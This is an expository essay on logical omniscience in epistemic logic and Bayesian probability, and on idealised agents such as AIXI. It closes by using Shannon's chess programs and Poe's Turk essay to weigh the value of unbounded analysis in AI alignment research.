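# Logical omniscience as a limit on intelligence, and the analysis of AI in the idealised limit

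## What logical omniscience is, and the two questions it raises

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, without having to work it out. The term comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), an agent is logically omniscient if, whenever it knows all the statements in a set and another statement follows logically from that set, it knows that statement too. Such an agent knows every theorem of logic, because a theorem follows from no premises at all. No person or machine has this property. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists still reason about agents that have it, because such agents are easy to describe and the question of what they would do often has an exact answer. Some artificial intelligence researchers treat the omniscient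 agent as a limit that more capable machines might approach, or as a simplified case for studying design problems.

Anyone who knows the rules of multiplication already has premises that determine the prime factors of 1,022,117, which are 1009 and 1013. But hardly anyone can see those factors just by looking at the number. Dividing by each prime in turn, starting from 2, reaches 1009 at the 169th attempt. It is faster to notice that the number is 4 less than the square of 1011, since a difference of two squares splits into (1011 − 2) times (1011 + 2), but noticing this also takes work. A logically omniscient agent has the factors as soon as it has the number and the rules, without doing any work.

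*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives an example in which someone multiplies two huge primes and honestly tells an agent the product. On the standard models of knowledge, the agent then knows both primes. A real computer needs far more steps to factor the product than to multiply the primes, and the gap widens as the numbers grow. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that the school method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, while the fastest known method of factoring an *n*-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on that difference.

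Aaronson opens his essay with a passage in which Alan Turing described the belief that all consequences of a fact spring to mind together with the fact. Turing called it "a very useful assumption under many circumstances" but added that people too easily forget it is false. The assumption is hard to drop, because a reasoner who drew no consequences at all would be just as unrealistic. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) says that a model should credit an agent with whatever one could reasonably expect it to work out, but not with more deduction than its time, memory and attention allow.

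### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of consequences

A logically omniscient agent can still be ignorant of many facts. Suppose a sealed box contains a computer running a program, and nobody outside knows which program it is. Even someone with unlimited powers of deduction could not work out what the box will do next without that fact. Now suppose instead that the program is printed out for anyone to read, and that it searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the primes, in fewer than a googol (10 to the power 100) symbols. A reader can understand every line and still have no idea whether the search will succeed, because they have all the facts they need but have not deduced the answer from them.

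Researchers call this second condition logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that can reason as if it knew a programming language and a program without knowing the program's output. The abstract of their paper appears in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Probabilities seem to apply naturally to such cases. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues use the digits of π as an example in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A reasoner with no quick way to compute a far-off digit should give about 10% probability to the claim that the digit is a 7. Yet the definition of π already determines the digit, so a logically omniscient agent would give that claim either 0%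 or 100%.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the omniscient side of the distinction with a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can hold every game he might be playing in his mind. He may not know which of them is on the screen, but for any given game he knows what result each sequence of button presses produces. Thinking faster would not help him, because he needs to look at the screen. Most real problems involve both kinds of ignorance, and any claim about what greater intelligence could achieve depends on how much of each is present.

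### Three strengths of the ideal

Writers use "logically omniscient" for ideals of different strength. The weakest is an agent that knows every statement that can be proved from some set of axioms. This is logical omniscience in the strict sense, applied to an agent that knows the axioms.

An agent could know every consequence of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and still not know every truth of arithmetic. The axioms suffice for all ordinary mathematics, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, some truths about whole numbers cannot be proved from them.

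The ideal that appears most often in discussions of AI is an agent that knows the outcome of every computation, including whether it ever halts. This agent's knowledge falls between that of the other two. If a program halts, quite modest axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it, because a proof can trace the run. If a program runs forever, the axioms may not prove that it does, so an agent that knows only their theorems could remain in doubt. An agent that knew every arithmetical truth would know whether each program halts, because "this program halts" translates into a statement about whole numbers. But even a program that could ask an infallible informant unlimited questions about halting could not work out all of arithmetic from the answers.

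Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that contains enough arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor disprovable. A program that derives truths from such axioms therefore always misses some. Turing proved that no program can determine for every program whether it halts. A program that could sort all statements into theorems and non-theorems of arithmetic could determine this, so no program can do that sorting either.

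### What a finite machine can reach

A bounded agent is one with finite time, memory and computation, which includes any agent that could exist. The economist Herbert Simon argued that such agents cannot optimise over all possible futures and instead look for solutions that are good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adopts this view as a foundation for present-day software agents.

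The results of Gödel and Turing are less absolute for a bounded agent than they sound. A quantity is computable if a program outputs it and halts. It is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses eventually settle on it, even if there is no way to tell when they have. The standard example is whether a given program halts. A second program can run the first and answer "no" until it stops, then "yes". This guess changes at most once and always ends up right, but someone who sees a "no" after a million years cannot tell whether it is final. The same method works for theorems, since a program can list all proofs and count a statement as unproved until its proof appears. It does not work for arithmetical truth as a whole, which is not even limit-computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on idealised learning agents, identifies the limit-computable functions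 with those that have an "anytime algorithm", a procedure that one can interrupt at any moment for its current best answer.

Some computable quantities are also out of reach because they take too long to compute. A program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 binary symbols by checking every string of that length. There are 2^1000 such strings, and Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the check is complete. Whether a much faster method exists is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

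Many of that theory's results and conjectures are worst-case bounds, which describe the hardest inputs of a given size and may be of little use for judging typical ones. Half of all whole numbers are easy to factor because they are divisible by 2, and the trick with squares works quickly on 1,022,117 because its two factors are so close together. A worst-case bound on factoring would concern numbers without such shortcuts. Nobody has proved a strong bound of this kind. The figure for factoring given above describes the best known method, and a better one may exist.

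### The ceiling and the method

One question is whether logical omniscience sets a ceiling on intelligence that is informative about the agents below it. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one in turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who has analysed this thesis, describes the process as continuing until the machines vastly exceed human intelligence. If this series has a top, the logically omniscient agent is an obvious candidate, since no agent could surpass it at deduction. But if every machine that anyone could build stays immeasurably far below that ceiling, it rules out none of the outcomes anyone wanted to predict.

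The other question is whether researchers should study advanced AI by reasoning about agents with unlimited computation. The Alignment Forum's entry *unbounded analysis* defines the term as working out what a program would do with more computing power than any physical machine could supply. The main argument for this method is that if nobody can solve a problem with infinite computing power, nobody can solve it with less. On this view, a researcher who cannot write even an impossibly slow program for a task is still confused about what the task is. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2020) makes the point in terms of relaxed problems. Removing a constraint never makes a problem harder, because every solution to the original still counts. So whatever remains unsolved with unlimited data and computation is a good candidate for the hard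 part.

This argument works only when the extra computing power goes to the person solving the problem. If an adversary or the environment gets the same power, the idealised problem may be harder than the real one.

Unbounded programs also call for caution because nobody can run them, so mistakes that a quick test would expose can survive for years. The idealisation may also remove the difficulty it was meant to clarify. In an example from *unbounded analysis*, an AI system must decide whether to trust a successor that it is designing. The problem disappears if the designer can simulate the successor exactly, but the designer must then be the larger of the two, and a theory of self-improvement cannot require every successor to be weaker than its predecessor. A commenter on johnswentworth's post also worried that some failures appear only in a particular infinite algorithm that no one intends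 to use, and johnswentworth agreed that trouble with one such algorithm does not show that a problem is hard.

The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. Someone might believe that no machine will ever come near logical omniscience and still find that reasoning about it is the quickest way to understand a problem.

### Four uses of an ideal agent

Much of the disagreement over idealised agents comes from confusing their different uses. An ideal can serve as an upper bound, a standard for evaluation, the end of a series of improving agents, or an approximate model of a real system, and it must meet different requirements for each use.

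An upper bound only has to be unbeatable on some stated measure. It can still be an upper bound if no program could compute it and nothing comes close to it.

A standard has to allow a comparison, as the definition of a bounded agent in *General agents contain world models* (2025) does. The definition has two parameters: a failure rate between 0 and 1, which limits how far the agent's chance of achieving a goal may fall short of an optimal agent's, and a maximum goal depth up to which that guarantee holds. The optimal agent serves only as a standard, and nobody claims that the bounded agent resembles it. Whether the standard is fair is open to dispute. Following Simon, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. By that test, a person who fails to factor 1,022,117 in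 ten seconds has made no mistake, even though they fall short of logical omniscience.

An ideal can be the limit of a series only if achievable agents converge on it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a process that assigns probabilities to logical statements and keeps revising them, and a program can compute every stage of it. They prove that the probabilities converge and that the limiting values respect every logical relation between the statements. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

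AIXI, the uncomputable agent that Marcus Hutter devised to plan with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, can serve one of these uses but not another. It is optimal by definition on its own measure of expected reward, so it can serve as an upper bound on that measure. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, which means that no program's successive guesses about its actions are sure to settle on the right ones. It therefore cannot be the limit of a computable series. They also showed that a version allowed to fall short of the best expected reward by some small fixed amount is limit-computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent needs to be limit-computable. That requirement is sensible for an ideal that agents are supposed to approach, but unnecessary for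 one used only as an upper bound.

Using an ideal as an approximate model is the most demanding of the four uses, because the real system must behave nearly as the ideal would in the respects that matter. Two adults who know noughts and crosses meet this condition, since they play about as well as omniscient players would. In other settings the assumption ruins the analysis. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives the example of computer security, where the adversaries of interest cannot factor large numbers. If an analyst models an eavesdropper as logically omniscient, the model is useful as an upper bound, because a cipher that is safe from this eavesdropper is safe from every real one. A cipher meets this standard when its key is random, as long as the message and never reused. But the model fails as an approximation of real eavesdroppers. A logically omniscient eavesdropper can factor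 any number without any computation, so the analyst would have to conclude that encryption based on factoring has never kept a message secret.

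## The perfect reasoner of epistemic logic and Bayesian probability

Logical omniscience came into epistemic logic as a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. H. von Wright began the formal study of epistemic logic in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) became its foundational text. Hintikka wanted a precise interpretation of sentences such as "she knows that it is raining", but the one he found fits only agents who know every logical consequence of what they know.

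### How possible worlds produce omniscience

Hintikka represented a person's knowledge by the situations that the person cannot rule out. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of someone who has not looked outside and so cannot rule out a situation in which it is raining or one in which it is dry. Seeing the rain rules out the dry one. Most logicians call these situations possible worlds, a usage that Hintikka later described as "a symptom of intellectual megalomania".

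A model of this kind consists of a set of worlds and a relation R, which links each world to the worlds that the agent cannot rule out there. The agent knows a sentence if it is true at every linked world. In symbols, with K for "the agent knows that":

*w* ⊨ Kφ if and only if *w*′ ⊨ φ for every *w*′ such that *w*R*w*′.

The worlds obey logic. "*p* and *q*" is true at a world exactly when both parts are, and "not *p*" is true exactly when *p* is not. A tautology such as "it is raining or it is not raining" is therefore true at every world, including every world the agent cannot rule out. So the agent knows every tautology, even one a million symbols long.

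If the agent knows *p* and also knows that *p* implies *q*, then both are true at every linked world. The implication would be false at any world where *p* is true and *q* is false, so *q* must also be true at every linked world, which means the agent knows *q*. The same argument applies to any collection of known sentences and anything that follows from them.

This reasoning applies regardless of how much the agent has thought. The number 1,022,117 is 1009 times 1013 in every world where arithmetic holds, so a person who has never tried to factor it counts as knowing that it is not prime.

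Jago distinguishes seven conditions that are usually called logical omniscience. One is that the agent knows every valid sentence. A much milder one is that an agent who knows φ also knows "φ or ψ", for any ψ. The strongest is that the agent knows everything its knowledge entails, and the other six follow from it. The distinctions are useful because a repair can remove one condition and leave others in place.

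### Hintikka's defence and Stalnaker's doubt

Hintikka noticed the problem in 1962 and kept his rules, but he reinterpreted them as describing what people's claims to knowledge commit them to. A man might say he knows several things that together entail *q*, and add that for all he knows *q* is false. Hintikka agreed that these statements could all be true. He called them indefensible because, if someone took the man through an argument he was willing to accept, it would be irrational of him to keep saying he did not know whether *q*.

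Roderick Chisholm objected that a true report of someone's ignorance is not indefensible, and that any criticism should be directed at the person's failure to draw the conclusion. Jago also faults the definition for depending on arguments the agent would accept. Almost anyone accepts that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but Hintikka's rules do not imply that anyone knows this, because it is not a truth of logic. Conversely, some valid arguments contain sentences too long for any human to read, and an intuitionist would reject others because they use certain classical forms of proof.

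Both problems disappear if the definition refers to logical proofs instead of arguments the agent would accept. But the defence is then only a restatement of the claim it was meant to support, that agents should know whatever logic can prove from what they know. Chisholm and Max Hocutt had already made this charge of circularity.

The charge is a good objection to Hintikka's justification, but his logic is still useful as a model of the information available to an agent. Computer scientists use it to study what a processor in a network could infer from the messages it has received. The designer does the reasoning, so treating the processor as logically omniscient often does no harm. But *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* cites a coordination problem in which acting optimally can require knowledge that probably no efficient program could compute.

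Robert Stalnaker took up the idealisation again in 1991, objecting that information processing makes no sense for a deductively omniscient agent, because such an agent already has anything a computation could deliver. This is a serious objection to using the ideal to study reasoning, because the ideal leaves out the process of reaching a conclusion, whereas a physicist who ignores friction still has motion to study.

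Stalnaker's own theory of belief made the problem hard to avoid. It identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds where the belief is true. Every mathematical truth is true in every possible world, so all mathematical truths have the same content, and nobody can fail to believe it. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, divides his response into two theories. According to the metalinguistic theory, deduction gives people information about language. Someone who factors 1,022,117 learns that the sentence "1,022,117 is composite" expresses a truth. According to the integration theory, deduction joins dispositions to act that previously worked separately.

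The usual objection to the metalinguistic theory is that the person already knew what the words and numerals meant. The truth of the sentence follows from those meanings, so a logically omniscient agent would also have known that the sentence was true. The integration theory explains how people can fail to combine two beliefs, but it leaves them logically omniscient about each group of beliefs they have combined.

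### One number, four repairs

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella compare four ways of modelling agents who are not logically omniscient. In one of their examples, Alice does not know whether a certain number is prime. Suppose the number is 1,022,117 and Alice has divided it by all 25 primes below 100 without finding a factor.

The syntactic approach attaches to each world a list of the sentences the agent knows there. "1,022,117 is composite" is missing from Alice's list, so she does not know it. This approach can represent any state of knowledge, but it can't be used to predict what Alice knows, because the modeller has to find that out before writing the list.

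The awareness approach keeps Hintikka's worlds and adds a list of sentences the agent is aware of. An agent knows a sentence when she is aware of it and it is true at every world she considers possible. Alice's number is composite at all of those worlds, so the model can represent her as not knowing this only by leaving the sentence off her awareness list. This works well for people who lack a concept, such as a planner who has never thought of a possible outcome of a military attack. It suits Alice less well, because she has the sentence in mind and regards the question as open.

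Algorithmic knowledge gives the agent a program that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a sentence. Alice's program tries only the primes below 100, so it returns "?". A program that tried primes up to 1009 would return "Yes". The approach works best when the modeller knows which procedure the agent uses. For example, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's standard model of an eavesdropper assumes that the eavesdropper can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it already has, but cannot break a cipher. The drawback in Alice's case is that "she knows the number is composite" now means that she knows it by one particular test.

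If a model allows impossible worlds, Alice can consider two worlds possible, one where the number is composite and one where it is prime. The second is logically impossible, but she has not discovered this. She knows neither sentence, because each is false at one of her worlds. Halpern and Pucella consider this the natural treatment of her case, although they admit it is often unclear which impossible worlds a model should include. They suggest generating worlds from a loose description. If Alice cares about three numbers, she starts with eight worlds, one for every combination of prime and composite, and discards some as she calculates. Seven of the eight are impossible. A quick test could eliminate any world where 3 is composite, but it would not reveal that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is prime.

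By 1975 Hintikka had come to accept impossible worlds. As Jago explains it, Hintikka models the universe as an urn of objects. Checking a sentence about "every" or "some" object requires a draw from the urn, and each further "every" or "some" nested inside the first requires another. The urn's contents stay fixed in an ordinary world but change in Hintikka's impossible worlds, though only after more draws than the sentence under discussion needs, so a reasoner who looks no deeper cannot notice. But the urn affects only words like "every" and "some". The words "and", "or" and "not" work as usual, so the agent still knows every tautology built from them alone, however long it is.

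### What changes when probability enters

The four approaches are equally powerful in the sense that, for any finite list of sentences, each has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. The proof for awareness relies on an agent that considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then trivially true at all the worlds it considers possible, so the agent knows exactly the sentences on its awareness list. If the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible, everything it knows must be true at that world, so it cannot know both *p* and "not *p*".

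Adding probability rules out the empty model, because probabilities must be assigned to worlds. Suppose Alice thinks it 60% likely that her number, 1,022,117, is prime. In an awareness model, the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. The number is composite in every world, so "1,022,117 is composite" has probability 1 even though Alice does not know it. The awareness list limits her knowledge without affecting her probabilities. An impossible-worlds model can assign 60% to a world where the number is prime and 40% to one where it is composite. Halpern and Pucella leave the syntactic and algorithmic approaches out of this comparison because knowledge does not depend on worlds in those approaches.

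The flexibility of impossible worlds has a drawback, which is that the only general restriction left on the probability of a single sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. A world may make a sentence and its negation both true, or neither, so their probabilities can add up to more or less than 1. An agent could be 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 90% sure that it will not.

Such an agent is too incompetent to be a good model of Alice, who makes simple inferences reliably and misses only the long ones. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that agents like Alice are hard to model. He begins with a letter in which the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he could reason about subtly impossible situations while rejecting blatantly impossible ones, but did not understand the distinction. Bjerring's moderately ideal agent never misses anything it can infer from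 its knowledge in a single step. A world is blatantly impossible if a single step is enough to expose its contradiction. Bjerring shows that if every world in a set settles every sentence and none is blatantly impossible, then the set contains no impossible worlds.

Take a world where *p*₁ is true, *p*₁ implies *p*₂, *p*₂ implies *p*₃ and so on up to *p*₁₀₀₀, but *p*₁₀₀₀ is false. The contradiction seems subtle, since it takes 999 steps to get from *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀₀. But every sentence in between must be either true or false in that world, so at some point a true sentence comes directly before a false one. A single step of inference at that point produces a contradiction, which makes the world blatantly impossible.

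If a modeller keeps worlds like this one, the modelled agents may miss the easiest inferences, but excluding all such worlds leaves only consistent worlds and logically omniscient agents. The modeller can avoid both results by letting worlds leave some sentences unsettled, but then needs a principled account of which ones.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* proposes a different restriction, based on subject matter. It adapts an example from Stalnaker about William III of England, who could know that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. He would be ignorant of "England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war or it cannot", although this is logically equivalent to what he knew. In the proposed logics, an agent who does not grasp the topic of a sentence is ignorant of it. This explains the king's ignorance but not ordinary failures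 of deduction. Under the paper's rule for ignorance of whether something is true, anyone who grasps the topic of a theorem is not ignorant of the theorem, so a reader who understood every word of a million-symbol tautology would know that it was true.

### A bet on a remote digit of π

Bayesian probability theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, has the same idealisation in its axioms. Every logical truth has probability 1, and if one sentence implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rest of arithmetic, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A reasoner who obeys the axioms must then be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

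Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* quotes the statistician L. J. Savage's remark that someone who has to bet on a remote digit would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory. That would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10% seems sensible, but it breaks the axioms.

The Dutch book argument, a common argument for the axioms, makes things worse for this bettor. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by an agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives 10% to a 7 should be willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is not a 7, a bookmaker can sell her the ticket, and she loses 10 cents in every possible world. If it is a 7, the bookmaker can buy the ticket from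 her, and she loses 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. But losing to someone who has done more arithmetic doesn't seem to prove that the bettor was irrational.

### Attempts to loosen the axioms

Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible for all a person knows. On his view, people must give probability 1 to a logical truth only when they know it is true, and they can know some premises without knowing what follows from them. Alice may then give 60% to her number being prime. A bookmaker who factors the number and wins money from her has exploited her ignorance, but her probabilities were still coherent. The main objection, which Garrabrant and colleagues raise, is that relaxing a rule until someone proves the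 implication leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Their logical induction criterion is an attempt to fill that gap.

I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thinking alone, and called them evolving and later dynamic probabilities. Alice's 60% is a good example. About 7% of the whole numbers near a million are prime, so she might begin at 7%. Among those with no prime factor below 100, roughly 60% are prime, so her probability should rise as she rules out small factors. It drops to zero if she gets as far as 1009, which divides the number. Good's idea describes well how a person's probabilities change while doing mathematics, and it anticipated later work on approximate coherence.

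It lacks a rule for how the probabilities should change. The ordinary Bayesian rule doesn't work here, because it gives the results of Alice's divisions probability 1 from the start, and learning something that already has probability 1 changes nothing. Even her starting point is debatable. The number ends in 7, so anyone can see at once that neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and about 18% of the numbers near a million that aren't divisible by 2 or 5 are prime.

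Daniel Garber's proposal of 1983 was an answer to the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour had raised. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. In 1915 Einstein derived the shift from general relativity, and physicists counted it as strong support for his theory. But by then the evidence *E* already had a probability of 1, or very nearly. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a theory *T* after learning *E*:

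P(*T* | *E*) = P(*E* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*E*).

If P(*E*) is 1, then P(*E* | *T*) is also 1 and the right-hand side is P(*T*), so the evidence cannot raise the probability of the theory.

Garber answered that physicists learned a logical fact in 1915, that *T* entails *E*. He added sentences of the form "*A* entails *B*" to the language and treated each as a statement with no internal structure. The main rule for them is that if *A* is true and *A* entails *B*, then *B* is true. He proved that an agent can be uncertain about every nontrivial sentence of this form without breaking the probability axioms. Discovering that *T* entails *E* can then raise the probability of *T*.

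Critics replied that Garber had shown only that this can happen, not why it should have happened in Einstein's case. His agent also remains omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which is still an enormous amount of knowledge, since the truth table of a formula with 300 distinct simple sentences has about 10^90 rows. His rules for "entails" are also so weak that other relations between sentences would satisfy them.

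In 2004 Haim Gaifman, who had earlier given the standard definition of coherent probabilities over logical sentences, offered an account of reasoning with limited resources. His reasoner works with a limited collection of sentences and the logical connections among them that her resources let her recognise. Her probabilities have to be coherent only within that collection. A finite person can satisfy this requirement, which removes the demand, remaining in Garber's account, for competence with formulas of any size. The account runs into difficulty when the collection grows. Alice may be perfectly coherent about a few statements on primes, then consider a hundred more whose connections with the first few force her to revise her probabilities. Coherence within each collection does not determine how she should move from one to the next, or which collection she should have started with.

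### Whether omniscience is a norm

These proposals all assume that a reasoner can fall short of omniscience without being at fault. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues instead that rationality requires logical omniscience. He holds that everyday judgements about who is rational are consistent with this requirement and even give a reason to accept it. People do not usually blame someone for missing a difficult theorem, but they can excuse the failure and still count it as a failure. On Smithies's account, the justification for beliefs about logic comes from logical facts, so Alice would have had justification for believing that her number is composite before she divided it by anything.

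The case against such a norm is that it gives a limited reasoner poor advice. Suppose two forecasters consider thousands of remote digits of π that neither can compute. For each digit, one says there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, and the other says 0%. Assume that a tenth of the digits are 7s, as calculations suggest, though nobody has proved this for π in general. The forecaster who says 0% agrees with the omniscient reasoner nine times out of ten, while the one who says 10% never does and so breaks the axioms every time. But if each forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), the forecaster who says 10% is more accurate, with an average penalty of 0.09 compared with 0.1.

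A defender of the norm can reply that the omniscient reasoner has a penalty of zero, so the ideal still provides the scale on which the 10% forecaster does better. This seems right, and it fits the use of an ideal as a standard for evaluation. But a person who cannot compute the digits cannot learn from the scale which probabilities to choose. Hacking and Good wanted advice on that choice, and omniscience cannot be part of the advice if a norm has to be something people can follow.

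Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, avoids the question of fault by treating epistemic logic as descriptive. She compares its perfect knowers with idealised scientific models, and counts Hintikka among the philosophers who saw the subject this way. On this view, a person who misses a consequence has violated no norm. The model is inaccurate about that person, and whoever uses it has to show that the inaccuracy does not matter for their purpose.

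Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that there is a more accurate model that is also general. Standard Bayesianism assumes that an agent has instant access to everything, and he would like to drop that assumption without specifying how the agent stores information. But some failures of access may depend on details of the agent's mind that cannot be described simply in terms of beliefs and probabilities. If so, any theory that captured Alice's mistakes would have to describe how Alice in particular does arithmetic.

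## Chess: a perfect program that cannot be run

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer. A logically omniscient player would know it as soon as it knew the rules. Modelling Alice's mistakes might require a detailed account of how she does arithmetic, but a short program is enough to describe perfect chess. The program works out every consequence of the rules, and no computer could finish running it.

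### A game small enough to search by hand

In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more matches from any one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose there are two piles, one with a single match and one with two. An exhaustive search starts from the final positions and works backwards. A player who faces only one pile wins by taking all of it. A player who faces two piles of one match each loses, because either move leaves the last match for the opponent.

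The first player has three opening moves, and the whole game can go only five ways. Taking the single match leaves a pile of two, and taking the whole pile of two leaves a single match, so the opponent wins in both cases. Taking one match from the pile of two leaves two single matches, and the opponent loses. The search has therefore found the only opening move that forces a win. Game theorists call this method minimax, because each player picks the move that minimises the damage the opponent's best reply can do.

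Nim also has a shortcut, which the mathematician Claude Shannon describes in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move is losing. Otherwise, that player is winning. Here the piles are 01 and 10, so each column has a single one and the first player wins. The rule works for piles far too large to search. Nobody knows a rule like this for chess, and Shannon thought there would probably never be one.

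### Shannon's two programs

A chess game cannot go on forever, because it is a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so in principle the method used on Nim also works on chess. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10^106 years.

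He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position. This would need only about 10^43 entries, because many games pass through the same position, but it is equally impractical.

Shannon concluded that a useful program should aim for skilful play instead of perfection, so he replaced the exact value of a position with an estimate. He counted a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. He deducted half a point for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and gave the king 200 points so that checkmate would outweigh everything else. The estimate is White's total minus Black's. The machine searches a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and applies minimax to the scores as if they were final results. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies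 hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move that leads to +1.

Looking three moves ahead for each side still meant scoring about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes at a microsecond each. A chess master who thought aloud at the request of the psychologist Adriaan de Groot considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon therefore preferred a selective program that would follow checks, captures and threats a long way and ignore moves that looked pointless. It would also wait until an exchange was over before scoring the position, because White might seem to be a queen ahead just before Black recaptured.

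### Poe, Babbage and the case for unbounded analysis

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger about the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton on show in Richmond, Virginia. He argued, correctly, that a person must be hidden inside it, partly on the grounds that no machine could play chess. In the essay, reprinted in batgirl's *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, Poe compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argues that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows inevitably from the one before. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent's will would disrupt any fixed sequence.

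Yudkowsky uses Poe as his main example in arguing for unbounded analysis. Poe noticed the real difficulty, the huge number of ways a game can branch, but he lacked the idea of a search tree, in which a fixed sequence of operations covers every choice the opponent might make. A faster machine would not have helped him, because he had no program to run on it. Yudkowsky describes this as being confused about the task. Shannon was not confused, because he could state a program that would play perfectly on a large enough computer. Yudkowsky believes that people working on AI alignment are still in Poe's position, since nobody can write a program that would be a benevolent AI if it ran on an impossibly large computer.

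He credits much of the progress between Poe and Shannon to Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others, who worked out what computation is before general-purpose computers existed. But he doesn't claim that an unbounded solution is most of the work. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years after Shannon's paper, and programmers needed several new ideas to get there.

Babbage complicates this history, because he had an answer to Poe in print some seventy years before Church and Turing. In *The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge*, a chapter of his 1864 memoirs, he claims to have shown that "every game of skill is susceptible of being played by an automaton". His automaton would check whether it could win at once and whether its opponent was threatening to. If neither was the case, it would look three or more moves ahead. The Spectator reported the claim in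 July 1864. Babbage was an engineer thinking about a particular machine, which suggests that designing real devices can clear up a confusion as well as abstract theory can. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that Babbage never finished his Analytical Engine and was also working on paper.

Babbage thought the Engine could easily handle the combinations that arise in chess. He seems to have compared their number with the number of states the Engine could be in, which doesn't show how long the Engine would take to go through all the combinations.

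Poe also pointed out that the Turk sometimes lost, and argued that a real machine would always win, because the principle that let it win one game would let it win every game. Shannon called this a non sequitur, since a machine might win only occasionally. But Poe was nearly right about exhaustive search, which never gets a worse result than the position guarantees. He had not considered a machine that plays approximately, which is the only kind anyone has built for the whole of chess.

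### How unbounded analysis can mislead

Assuming that a designer can simulate its successor exactly removes the hard part of the designer's problem. In chess, the same mistake would be to assume a player who already has the value of every position. Such a player can choose a move with one line of code, but we learn nothing from that code about how to evaluate a position. One of Yudkowsky's warning signs is that a paper was too easy to write. He recommends stating exactly what the solution left out and then requiring the next solution to include it.

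The difficulty may also be hidden in an undefined term. He imagines a theorist whose ideal program always plays the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". A programmer could write the code that displays the board and use random numbers for goodness until a proper method was ready, but would then find that the theory contained no such method. Shannon could have made a similar mistake. He cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but calls it an existence theorem because it gives no practical way to tell which. Shannon's perfect player is a program because working backwards from the end of the game defines the value of a position in steps that a computer could follow.

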